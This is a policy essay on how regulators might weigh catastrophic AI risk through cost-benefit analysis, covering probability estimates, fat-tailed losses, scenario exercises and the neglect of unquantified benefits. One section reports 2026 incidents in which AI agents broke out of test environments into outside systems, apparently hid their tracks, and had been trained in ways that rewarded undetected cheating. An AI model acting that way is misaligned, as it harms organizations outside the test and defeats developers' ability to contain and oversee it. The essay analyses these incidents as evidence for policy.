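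A Dutch book also works only against someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Two experts who put the yearly chance of an AI accident at 1 in 100 and 1 in a million can both be consistent, so the argument gives an official no reason to believe one over the other.

The social theorist Jon Elster objected that a political scientist could be pressed into giving a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but that nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that the biases that distort people's estimates also distort any rule of thumb they would use instead, so officials should try to improve their estimates. That is good advice where forecasters get feedback, as weather forecasters do, who improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. But forecasters of AI catastrophe have never had a result to check their estimates against.

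AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe lack the justification that public policy needs to be legitimate. Forecasters who want a base rate look to past economic transformations or to accidents that caused mass deaths, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Unlike a person betting their own money, a government that acts on a hunch imposes the costs on other people, so it owes them a reason they can examine.

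### Numbers with written reasons

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to publish both a number and the reasons for it. He worries that agencies may take risky actions without considering whether those actions make a catastrophe more likely, or may demand impossibly firm evidence before they protect anyone. In 2022, he knew of no public regulatory assessment that tried to value preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or an AI catastrophe. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round some small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

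He makes three proposals, which apply to threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people:

- **An amendment to Circular A-4.** Agencies would quantify catastrophic risks as far as possible and take account of fat tails. If the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they would also have to make a plausible case for the rule in words.
- **A set of non-binding principles.** These would cover the many government decisions that are not rules, such as which research to fund. Agencies would keep a register of relevant risks and would not ignore a risk just because it fell below an arbitrary probability.
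- **An executive order.** Each relevant agency would send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of probability and damage, the uncertainty around them, and proposals for action.

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* recommends rewording the White House guidance. An agency that could not quantify a likelihood with confidence would have to say so, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, and summarize the credible evidence. It would also have to assess the outcome by methods that scientists generally accept, at least describing alternative scenarios. An unlikely catastrophe would still count as "reasonably foreseeable" if credible evidence supported it and the analysis did not rest on pure conjecture.

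Phillips-Robins's assessment of the AI testing rule would give a probability, probably as a wide range, while the Center's would describe several possible disasters and might give no probability. The Center's version shows the limits of what anyone knows more clearly, but an agency can also cite those limits to avoid the subject. EPA, for example, cited uncertainty when it dropped the health benefits of its gas turbine rule from the monetary total. If an agency publishes a range and names who believes each end of it, critics can at least dispute those figures.

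### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Even if everyone agreed on the yearly chance of an AI disaster that costs more than $1 billion, the analyst would still need the average cost of such a disaster. That average depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger.

Heights follow a roughly normal distribution, in which extremes are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Changes in share prices have fat tails, meaning that extremes are more common than in a normal distribution. Phillips-Robins reports that between 1871 and 2021 the S&P 500's largest monthly rise was 50.3 percent and its largest monthly fall was 26.4 percent. Under a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the records would have been around 16 and 15 percent. Pandemics have fat tails too, and the deadliest few have killed more people than all the others combined.

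The Pareto distribution is a simple model of a fat tail. For losses that start at $1 billion, the chance that a disaster costs more than *x* billion dollars is

P(loss > *x*) = 1 / *x*^α

where α is the tail exponent. The lower it is, the fatter the tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is α / (α − 1) billion dollars. An exponent of 1.5 therefore gives an average of $3 billion, and an exponent of 1.1 gives $11 billion. At 1 or below, the average is infinite, because the larger losses do not become rare fast enough for the sum to settle.

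One way to get a finite average is to cap the losses, counting any disaster above some limit as if it cost exactly that much. The last two columns show the average, in billions of dollars, under two caps:

| Tail exponent | Disasters above $100 billion | Average, no cap | Cap of $1 trillion | Cap of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.6% | 11 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
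| 1.0 | 1.0% | infinite | 7.9 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | infinite | 15.9 | 46 |

The cap hardly affects the average when the exponent is 1.5, but when the exponent is 0.8, raising the cap from $1 trillion to $100 trillion nearly triples the average. The analyst has no evidence for choosing either cap.

Past losses would be a poor guide even if AI had a long record of them. At an exponent of 1.1, disasters above $100 billion account for 63 percent of the average loss, though fewer than 1 in 100 disasters are that large. An analyst with 20 past disasters to study would have an 88 percent chance of finding none above $100 billion, and the average loss on record would then look reassuringly low.

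The economist Martin Weitzman found a more extreme version of this problem in climate policy. According to Phillips-Robins, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a 90 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause two to five degrees of warming, which implies a 5 percent chance of more than five degrees. Warming above about six degrees is very unlikely if the probability distribution is normal, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 percent. Scientists do not know which distribution is right because they have no good estimate of the likelihood of the processes that would cause such extreme warming.

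Economists usually assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer you are. In many of their standard formulas, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman's dismal theorem shows that, under these formulas, the expected harm is infinite if the tail is fat enough, which would imply that society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the danger.

For example, suppose the badness of living on a fraction *c* of today's consumption is 1/*c*, so that living on a tenth is 10 times as bad as life today and living on a hundredth is 100 times as bad. Suppose also that the chance of falling to a tenth is 1 in 100, to a hundredth 1 in 1,000, to a thousandth 1 in 10,000, and so on. Each step is a tenth as likely as the one before but ten times as bad, so each adds 0.1 to the expected badness, and the total grows without limit if the steps go on forever.

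The analyst has to stop somewhere, and human extinction is the obvious place. Phillips-Robins thinks it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death for the sake of other things. But the answer then depends on the value the analyst assigns to extinction, and Phillips-Robins calls that choice arbitrary. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner gave a minimum estimate of $600 trillion, and others have proposed much more.

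William Nordhaus, who built one of the main economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. Besides a fat tail, it requires that the harm of losing consumption rise without limit as consumption nears zero, and fast enough to outweigh the falling probabilities. A society with such preferences would pay almost everything it had to remove even a minute chance of extinction. No society behaves this way, which suggests that the assumed preferences are wrong.

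Nordhaus's reply avoids an infinite answer, but the finite answer is still unreliable because nobody knows the tail exponent for AI disasters, or even whether they follow a Pareto distribution. In such cases, Phillips-Robins advises doing the calculation anyway and treating the result as a hint about the direction policy should take.

### Pascal's mugging

If very large losses can dominate a cost-benefit analysis, anyone who can imagine a large enough loss can justify almost any policy. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Posner gives the example of particle accelerators, which some scientists suggested might create a "strangelet", a clump of matter that could collapse the Earth into an extremely dense ball. The chance was minuscule, but if extinction is bad enough, regulators who followed the analysis would have banned the machines.

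The testing rule could pass the same way. If extinction is valued at Posner's $600 trillion, the rule justifies its $500 million cost by lowering the yearly chance of extinction by just 1 in 1.2 million. No evidence could show whether a rule has had an effect that small.

Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this objection to AI regulation in *Rules for Robots*. He thinks people use extinction as a "sledgehammer" to end policy debate. In such cases he would set cost-benefit analysis aside and ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and proof that the proposed rule would solve it. But he accepts strict controls where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would probably give people easy methods of producing dangerous pathogens.

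Broughel's objection is strong against a claim of 1 in 1.2 million, but weaker against the people who worry most about AI, because their probabilities are not tiny. Someone who believes that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone may be badly wrong, but is not asking us to act on a remote possibility. Broughel's demand for evidence also works badly for disasters that can happen only once. He presumes that early signs of trouble would come before an AI apocalypse, and much of his case for waiting depends on that.

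An official also can't simply ignore all small probabilities. Phillips-Robins asks us to compare saving one life for certain with a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million. The gamble is clearly better. If we then lower the probability slightly and raise the number of lives enormously, the new gamble seems better still. After enough of these steps, the chance of saving anyone can be as small as we like. We must either accept the final gamble or say that at some step, a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more people was worse than the gamble before it.

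He suggests a partial way out, which is to trust a claim less the larger it is. Suppose that the effects of past programmes follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero lives saved and a typical spread of 100 lives either way. Suppose also that the typical error in a claim is as large as the claim itself. If someone claims that a new programme will save *B* lives, the best estimate of its true effect is

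*B* × 100² / (100² + *B*²)

Exaggerating a claim beyond a certain point weakens the case. A claim of 10 lives is worth 9.9 lives, a claim of 100 is worth 50, a claim of 1,000 is worth 9.9, and a claim of 1 million is worth 0.01.

This result depends on the normal distribution. If a few past programmes had saved millions of lives, a claim to save 1 million would be much more credible. The remedy for Pascal's mugging therefore works best where tails are thin, and less well for pandemics, at least, which have fat tails.

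### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues try to produce better estimates by having one group of people imagine disasters and another group put numbers on them. They call this dark speculation. It goes in rounds:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened.
2. Underwriters, whose job is to price insurance risks, estimate how likely the catastrophe is and how much it would cost.
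3. Meanwhile the underwriters watch for real disasters and revise their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined disasters.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimates, then writes another story.

The US Treasury already runs part of this process for terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specified the street corner and the wind, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI model to help develop a nerve agent, then releases it on the New York subway. Writing out the stages shows where someone could intervene, for example by monitoring what users ask the model.

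Their model treats each kind of catastrophe as a series of sudden losses. The expected yearly loss is λ × ξ, where λ is the number of such events per year and ξ is the average damage. An analyst who looks only at history will notice an imagined danger with probability π, and so underestimates the loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. Suppose underwriters put the chance of a $100 billion cyberattack at 1 in 200 a year, which makes the expected loss $500 million a year. If analysts who rely on history have a 20 percent chance of noticing the danger, they miss $400 million of that loss on average. Such analysts also underestimate how much losses could vary from year to year.

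In the model, speculation helps most in the early rounds, before other analysts notice the same dangers. Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate also helps. A writer may produce a terrifying story that sceptical underwriters judge almost impossible. If the underwriters panic, their inflated estimates could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI for no good reason.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues measure the other analysts' errors against the underwriters' own estimates, and they concede that estimates can't be checked against real outcomes when the disaster hasn't happened. If underwriters consistently overestimate AI risk, the process will repeat their mistake every round.

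A detailed scenario helps people estimate the damage and find ways to prevent it. But each added detail makes the scenario less likely, even though readers tend to find it more believable. The chance that a bomb will go off on one particular corner at 11 a.m. is practically zero. The agency needs the chance that any similar attack will happen, and someone has to decide which attacks count as similar.

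*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposed that the government run such an exercise for AI. The proposal is modeled on the yearly "data call" of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the September 11 attacks to share extreme losses between insurers and the government. The Treasury started the data calls in 2016 and made them mandatory for all but small insurers in 2017, when more than 700 companies may have taken part. The whole program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

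In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, had estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

The insurers estimate the losses from an attack but not its likelihood. An AI version of the data call would therefore improve the estimate of *L*, the damage term in the break-even formula, but leave *p*, the probability, as uncertain as before. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. It can do that only if the underwriters also estimate probabilities, as they do in the full version of dark speculation.

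Experience with cyberattacks suggests that even losses would be hard to estimate. Graham Steele, then a Treasury official, warned that insurers' cyber models depend heavily on their assumptions and may produce different results for extreme scenarios (Steele, in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Graham Steele*). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the terrorism program was not designed for cyber risk. Congress created it because insurers had stopped covering terrorism, whereas cyber insurers still sell policies but worry that one attack could hit many customers at once.

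AI catastrophes could be larger than either. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that an AI-assisted cyberattack would cause many of the same losses that insurers already estimate, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. Their reply seems a fair argument for trying a cheap experiment, but it is less convincing for loss of control, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts among the extreme risks that need purpose-built arrangements. Insurers also have little reason to model a disaster that kills everyone, because they would never have to pay claims for it.

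### What the incidents of 2026 add

These methods remain largely untried on AI, and public debate relies instead on personal estimates, which people in the field call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, Elon Musk around 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10 and 25 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls any such figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, so they are not all estimating the same thing.

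Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, sees roughly a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next decade, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*. Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 1 in 95 a year. If he is right and the $500 million rule removes a tenth of the danger, the rule easily passes the break-even test.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal distrust such numbers. They have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe, and that work taught them to ask how the disaster would happen and what assumptions lie behind a precise-looking figure. They apply this to a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gases to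 kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI that could take over enough industry to do that couldn't also build more warheads.

They are right to insist on an account of how the disaster would happen, and cost-benefit analysis gives another reason to require one. A probability of doom alone can at best supply *p*. The analyst also needs *r*, the share of the danger that the rule removes, and can't estimate it without that account. The computer scientist Stephen Casper expects a major AI-assisted terrorist attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded company model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run (interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026)). If so, a rule that tested only the best-protected models would have a low *r*, however high *p* was.

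The incidents of 2026 give analysts their first substantial evidence about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia that year. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* describes agents that seemed to conspire to hide their tracks.

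The Breakthrough writers see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case were acting on wishes of their own. They say that training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with the safeguards it uses in commercial products switched off. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits, and complain that people have drawn conclusions about conditions far beyond those in which the behaviour occurred.

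This is a good reason not to use the incidents to estimate how often commercial products will misbehave. But the comparison with test flights is less reassuring than the writers intend, because a test pilot flies over empty ground, while these agents got into the systems of organizations that had no part in the test. Loss of control could also begin before a model is on sale. The incidents are about as direct as evidence can be about the chance that AI developers will fail to contain their own agents, and they are surely the kind of early sign that Broughel expected.

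The incidents provide much less evidence about mass deaths. To kill a million people, an escaped agent would have to reach systems on which lives depend, get past the people defending them, and do damage that nobody could repair in time. The incidents show that agents can get out and reach some government systems, but they provide almost no information about the later stages.

The absence of mass deaths is not very reassuring either. If 300 independent breaches cause no mass deaths, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such breaches would. With hundreds of breaches a year, a rate near that limit could still mean several disasters annually. And the breaches were not independent, since many agents worked together. If they amount to five separate events, the limit rises to 45 percent.

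The incidents should still shift people's estimates somewhat. Suppose two estimates of the yearly chance of a disaster, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, are equally credible. Their average is about 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that incidents like those of 2026 were three times as likely if the higher estimate is correct as if the lower one is. The higher estimate should now get 75 percent of the weight instead of 50, which raises the average to about 1 in 1,300. An official using the $500 million rule's threshold of 1 in 2,600 would have passed the rule both before and after the incidents. Someone who started out 95 percent sure of the lower estimate would have moved from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 7,000, and would still reject the rule.

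Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* relays a report that many insiders expect a catastrophic AI event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out banking, internet access or even power and water. Amodei has warned of "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" from a swarm of agents, which Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, calls "far-fetched". By late 2027 we should know whether the insiders were right about the timing. If no such event happens, there would be less reason to trust their forecasts of cyberattacks, but the estimated odds of extinction would barely change.

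## Why costs that are easy to measure count for more

An assessment of the AI testing rule would compare a fairly firm cost with a benefit that nobody can estimate well. American guidance tells officials to consider effects that have no price, so in principle they can weigh the two fairly. In practice, the benefit tends to count for less at each successive stage, from the first estimates to review in court, even when nobody involved dislikes the rule.

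### From a company's payroll to an empty cell

The companies that a rule covers hold most of the information about its cost. An AI developer knows how many engineers run its safety tests and what it pays them. If each of 20 developers spent 125,000 hours a year on the required tests, at $200 an hour, the rule would cost $500 million a year. Anyone who doubts this total can challenge the hours or the wage, and the developers have a strong incentive to send the agency their own figures because they will pay for the tests.

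The benefit of a rule that requires safety testing is that it prevents attacks, and nobody keeps records of attacks that didn't happen. Even if testers find a dangerous flaw and the company repairs it, we can't tell whether anyone would have used it. The people whose lives the rule saved won't write to the agency to support it, because they don't know that it saved them.

In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act adds to the imbalance by making agencies estimate how much time people will spend on government forms. According to OMB's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025), independent agencies have largely monetized the costs of disclosure rules for this reason, but generally haven't monetized the costs of provisions that change how markets are regulated. So costs that are easy to count can draw attention away from other costs as well as from benefits.

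The agency then has to summarize everything in a table. Its experts might think the testing rule's yearly benefit is equally likely to be $50 million, $500 million or $5 billion. The average is $1.85 billion, nearly four times the cost. An economist may find this range too wide to publish and describe the benefit in a paragraph instead. The table then shows $500 million in costs beside an empty cell, and a reader who adds up the table counts the benefit as zero, which is lower than even the most pessimistic estimate. The cost is uncertain too, but a range of, say, $400 million to $600 million is narrow enough that the economist will readily publish it.

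Official instructions can encourage this reading. In *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, the legal scholar Sinden (2019) points out that the EPA's 2010 guidelines told analysts to calculate net benefits "even if important benefits or costs cannot be monetized". An analyst can write "+B" after the total, where B stands for whatever is missing, but the agency did this in only 13 of the 45 EPA analyses Sinden examined.

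Some economists deliberately count unquantified effects as zero. Robert Hahn did so for dozens of the 136 regulations in a well-known study, including rules that required double hulls on oil tankers and limited toxic pollutants in drinking water. He argued that a zero gives agencies a reason to produce figures, that any other number would be arbitrary, and that officials can still consider the missing effects afterwards. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, reject all three arguments. They respond that the incentive is useless when an agency can't get the data, that an informed guess is less arbitrary than a zero nobody believes, and that Hahn can't fault officials for issuing a rule that fails his test if they may override the total by citing missing effects.

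### How often the benefits are missing

Of 30 major federal rules in fiscal year 2023, OMB reported that agencies put a money value on the costs but not the benefits of ten, and on the benefits but not the costs of one. Agencies may have counted some of the missing benefits in other units, such as cases of illness. *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) says that these 11 rules, or 36.7 percent, "did not quantify either costs or benefits", which could be misread to mean that agencies estimated neither.

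Benefits were also the side more often missing in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, according to OMB (2024), and in the 106 major rules of 2010 to 2013 that Masur and Posner examined:

| Major rules | Figures for both sides | Costs only | Benefits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2013 (Masur and Posner) | 50 | 36 | 9 |
| Fiscal years 2020–2022 (OMB) | 31 | 58 | 3 |
| Fiscal year 2023 (OMB) | 19 | 10 | 1 |

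Across the three periods, agencies gave figures for costs alone eight times as often as for benefits alone. The first column makes their analyses look more complete than they were, because only two of Masur and Posner's 50 rules with figures for both sides had complete figures. For another 11 rules, which the table omits, agencies gave no figure for either side.

Leaving a benefit unmeasured matters little if the benefit is small. Sinden examined whether this was true of the benefits left unmeasured by the EPA, which has a reputation as the American agency that does cost-benefit analysis best. She started with 52 analyses of major rules from October 2002 to September 2015 and excluded seven, four of them because they loosened regulation. Since she could not measure the missing benefits herself, she recorded how the agency described them. In 36 of the remaining 45 analyses, or 80 percent,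 the EPA left out benefits that it called "important", "significant", "substantial" or similar. It used these descriptions without qualification in 27 analyses and hedged them in nine, with words such as "potentially".

The agency chose these adjectives, and an agency that wants its rule to survive has a reason to overstate the importance of whatever it couldn't price. But some omissions were plainly large. When the EPA limited arsenic in drinking water, it gave no figure for five of the seven cancers associated with arsenic.

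In more than two-thirds of the analyses, the EPA cited a lack of time, money or resources to explain why benefits were missing. It often lacked basic data on how dangerous a substance was or how many people were exposed to it. It never said that a benefit was missing because it couldn't be measured in money. Many benefits were therefore missing because the agency didn't have the means to study them.

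Airborne particles were the main exception, because researchers had studied their effects on health for decades. Of the 33 analyses under the Clean Air Act, 15 monetized only the benefits of reducing particles, and in four more, reducing particles accounted for at least 99 percent of the monetized benefits. For 13 of the 15 rules aimed at toxic pollutants such as benzene and arsenic, the EPA put no money value on reducing those pollutants. Ten of those 13 rules still had monetized benefits, because the same measures also reduced particles.

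In a rule on offshore drilling, regulators did not measure the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely. After the BP oil spill of 2010, the Department of the Interior required new safety measures on deepwater wells. The only benefit it claimed was preventing another such spill. Masur and Posner report that it estimated the chance at 1 in 4,123 for each new well, since companies had drilled 4,123 deepwater wells and one had failed catastrophically. It then said it couldn't estimate how much the measures would reduce that chance, although it knew of a Canadian study of similar measures. It also put no value on avoiding a spill.

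By February 2013, the spill had cost BP $42.2 billion. If the chance of such a spill is 1 in 4,123 per well, the expected loss is about $10 million per well, and measures that halved the risk would be worth about $5 million per well. The department could not have known BP's final bill in 2010, and Masur and Posner consider its probability estimate crude. Even so, a rough estimate like this would have been more informative than leaving the figure blank.

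### What judges have asked for

In the United States, companies can challenge a rule in court, where judges read the agency's analysis. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), business groups challenged a rule that required companies to include shareholders' own board candidates in the voting materials they send out. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had issued the rule and was required by law to consider its effects on efficiency, competition and the raising of capital. The federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down, partly because the commission hadn't quantified certain costs or explained why it couldn't, including what companies would spend on campaigns against candidates they opposed. The judges also found too little evidence that the rule would improve boards or raise the value of shares.

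Four years later, in *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court considered a rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. The rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, and the EPA had put the monetized benefits of reducing mercury at about $5 million. That figure covered only lost IQ among children whose mothers ate freshwater fish caught for recreation. The agency also described damage to memory, the heart and the immune system, and harm to wildlife, but gave no figures for them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it would not be rational "to impose billions of dollars in economic costs in return for a few dollars" of benefit.

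The EPA lost because it had refused to consider cost when it first decided whether to regulate. The Court expressly did not require it to put a price on every advantage and disadvantage, so Masur and Posner go a little too far, as a matter of law, in calling the missing figures fatal to the rule. But the cost-benefit ratio of 1,920 to 1 clearly influenced the majority. That ratio left out the benefits of removing particles with the same equipment. With those included, the EPA estimated total benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year.

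Judges have sometimes objected when agencies left benefits unquantified. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California ruled against the Department of Transportation's highway safety agency, which had set fuel economy standards without putting a value on lower carbon emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied widely but said the value was certainly not zero. Masur and Posner describe such rulings as rare.

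An agency's lawyers can learn from these cases that a company that sues will bring detailed figures for its own costs, and that the agency has to answer them. The people who would benefit from AI testing are scattered across the country, mostly don't know they would benefit, and are much less likely to hire an economist to estimate those benefits.

### The EPA's decision of January 2026

The gas turbine rule described in the first section limits nitrogen oxides from new turbines, which power companies, oil and gas producers and data centres use. These gases help to form ozone and fine particles, both of which can cause early death. The EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) gives harm to human health as an example of a market failure that may justify federal intervention, because turbine operators do not fully account for it. Yet the agency,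 which used to put a money value on reducing that harm, did not do so for this rule.

The EPA objected to the "false sense of precision" in its old dollar figures. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes a passage in which the agency also argued that the health effects had become more uncertain as emissions fell. The EPA further complained that it had published single figures instead of just ranges, and that most of the benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants had come from reducing fine particles and ozone. Sinden's data support the last complaint, at least for fine particles.

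When the Biden administration proposed stricter limits on turbine emissions in 2024, less than two years before the final rule, EPA analysts valued the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule will reduce emissions by much less, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines* notes, so that figure doesn't apply to it. But the agency could have applied the same method to the smaller reduction.

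In their Resources for the Future report, Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) answer the EPA point by point. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits, so he is partly defending his own work. They say the agency had published ranges and confidence bounds for decades. It had also surveyed experts on how strongly particles affect death rates, and when two major studies disagreed, it gave a separate estimate from each. The EPA could have published only the ranges if single figures were the problem.

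Hubbell and Krupnick's best argument is that cost estimates are uncertain too, because nobody can predict how cheaply engineers will learn to meet a new standard. They say the EPA discussed this uncertainty in six lines, without figures, and concluded that its cost estimates might be too high. It published them anyway. Whether or not the health estimates were sound, the agency held them to a stricter standard than the cost estimates.

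When commenters objected that omitting dollar values would make the health gains look smaller, the EPA answered that the estimates were too uncertain for a formal regulatory analysis, according to Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*. The agency says it will return to dollar values when it has enough confidence in the models, but it doesn't specify how much is enough in the passages its critics quote.

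Because particle reductions have accounted for so much of the monetized benefits, the change could have large effects on future rules. With particles included, the mercury rule's benefits were roughly four to nine times its cost. Without them, the EPA's table would have shown $9.6 billion in costs and $5 million in benefits, even though the equipment and the effect on people's lungs would have been the same.

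It is unclear how much freedom the law gives the agency here. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under George W. Bush and now works at the law firm Bracewell, said in January 2026 that the agency must consider both benefits and costs, but that the courts had not ruled on exactly how (Bracewell 2026). A challenger could cite the 2008 ruling on carbon emissions, but it doesn't bind the appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges to national air standards.

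### When the agency repeals a rule

If an agency repeals the AI testing rule, the $500 million that developers save becomes the benefit and the lost protection becomes the cost. Sinden excluded deregulatory rules from her sample because their hard-to-quantify effects tend to fall on the cost side. An agency that can't put a dollar value on the protection will show a $500 million gain from repealing the rule, just as it would show a $500 million loss from adopting it.

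An agency can also make a rule's costs appear to exceed its benefits by reclassifying some of the benefits as unquantifiable. In 2017 the EPA wanted to repeal an Obama-era rule that protected wetlands. Sinden notes that the agency treated as unquantifiable some benefits that the earlier analysis had quantified. This cut the estimated benefits by 85 to 90 percent, so they no longer exceeded the costs.

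OMB's October 2025 memo lets agencies cite unquantified liberty in support of a repeal. That is defensible on its own, because liberty is hard to price and may still matter. But an agency that counts unpriced liberty as a gain has no good reason to disregard the unpriced safety that people lose. Describing both in words would at least let readers compare them. An analysis that mentions only the liberty favors the repeal, because it counts an unpriced gain and omits an unpriced loss.

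### Rules that nobody proposes

Often an agency never writes an analysis at all. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that this is the main reason cost-benefit analysis has done so little about catastrophes. Agencies choose what to work on under pressure from courts, Congress, the White House, interest groups and the news, and no formal procedure makes them compare the costs and benefits of the subjects they might take up. They analyse a rule only after they have decided to pursue it, and OIRA reviews what they send.

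Suppose the testing rule would cost $500 million a year and bring $1.3 billion in annual benefits. Economists will examine every assumption if the agency proposes the rule, but if it never does, no official document will record that the public loses $800 million a year in net benefits.

The law treats action and inaction differently too. An agency that issues a rule has to gather evidence, give reasons and answer public comments, and opponents of the rule can sue. Courts can order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed, but Livermore says the burden on plaintiffs is so heavy that this power hardly matters.

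The system would work well if agencies were always eager to propose every rule they could, because review would then remove the bad ones. Some economists have argued that officials behave this way because they want bigger budgets and more power. Livermore calls this a caricature. The head of an agency doesn't earn more when its budget grows, and a major rule brings years of work, political attacks and a real chance of defeat in court.

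Livermore expects catastrophic risks to be especially neglected. Responsibility for them is often unclear, and in 2022 no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI as the EPA has on pollution. Most of the people at risk can't vote in American elections, because they live abroad or have not yet been born. Voters and officials also reason badly about small probabilities. Livermore grants that this poor reasoning can also increase concern about a risk, since people exaggerate dangers they have seen in films.

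OIRA has occasionally pushed agencies to act. Under George W. Bush, it sent a dozen public "prompt letters" asking for specific measures, and one urged the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with labels for trans fats. Livermore proposes that OIRA do this regularly for catastrophes, looking across the government for risks that nobody is managing and for worthwhile ways to reduce them. OIRA would need more staff. Its economists would also lack the probabilities discussed in the previous section, but they would have to deal with that problem in public and before a disaster.

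Demands for proof can also keep a rule off the agenda. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to setting the standard of evidence for regulation so high that officials systematically neglect dangers that are hard to study, though they don't object to evidence itself. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that the first AI rules should help governments learn about the risks.

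That is a sensible place to start, because developers hold much of the evidence an agency would need. But a rule requiring developers to report test results has the same problem as a rule requiring the tests. Its cost can be counted in staff hours, but nobody knows how valuable the information is until they have it.

### Blanks that excuse bad rules and blanks that hide costs

Masur and Posner believe that leaving benefits unquantified also helps agencies regulate too much. A published estimate gives opponents something to attack and may show that the rule fails a cost-benefit test. An agency can avoid both problems by saying that the benefits are large but impossible to quantify. For example, when the Department of Labor issued a rule in 2013 to improve how federal contractors hire military veterans, it listed equity among the benefits that are hard to quantify. Masur and Posner reply that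 the department could have estimated the gains from matching veterans with jobs. They add that veterans had lower unemployment and higher median incomes than other people, so it was not obvious that the rule made anything more equal.

One proposal is for agencies to publish their best guess, say how they will check it, and revise it as evidence comes in. This would work for many ordinary rules. For an AI catastrophe, an agency could publish the guess but might wait a very long time for the evidence.

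Agencies also issue rules without putting a dollar value on their benefits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *White House report reveals tens of billions in new annual regulatory costs* counts 208 major rules since 2001 for which the government reported costs but no monetized benefits. Together they cost about $94 billion a year. The institute, which favours less regulation, sees this as a large burden that nobody has justified, but supporters of regulation could equally see it as evidence that officials took unpriced benefits seriously.

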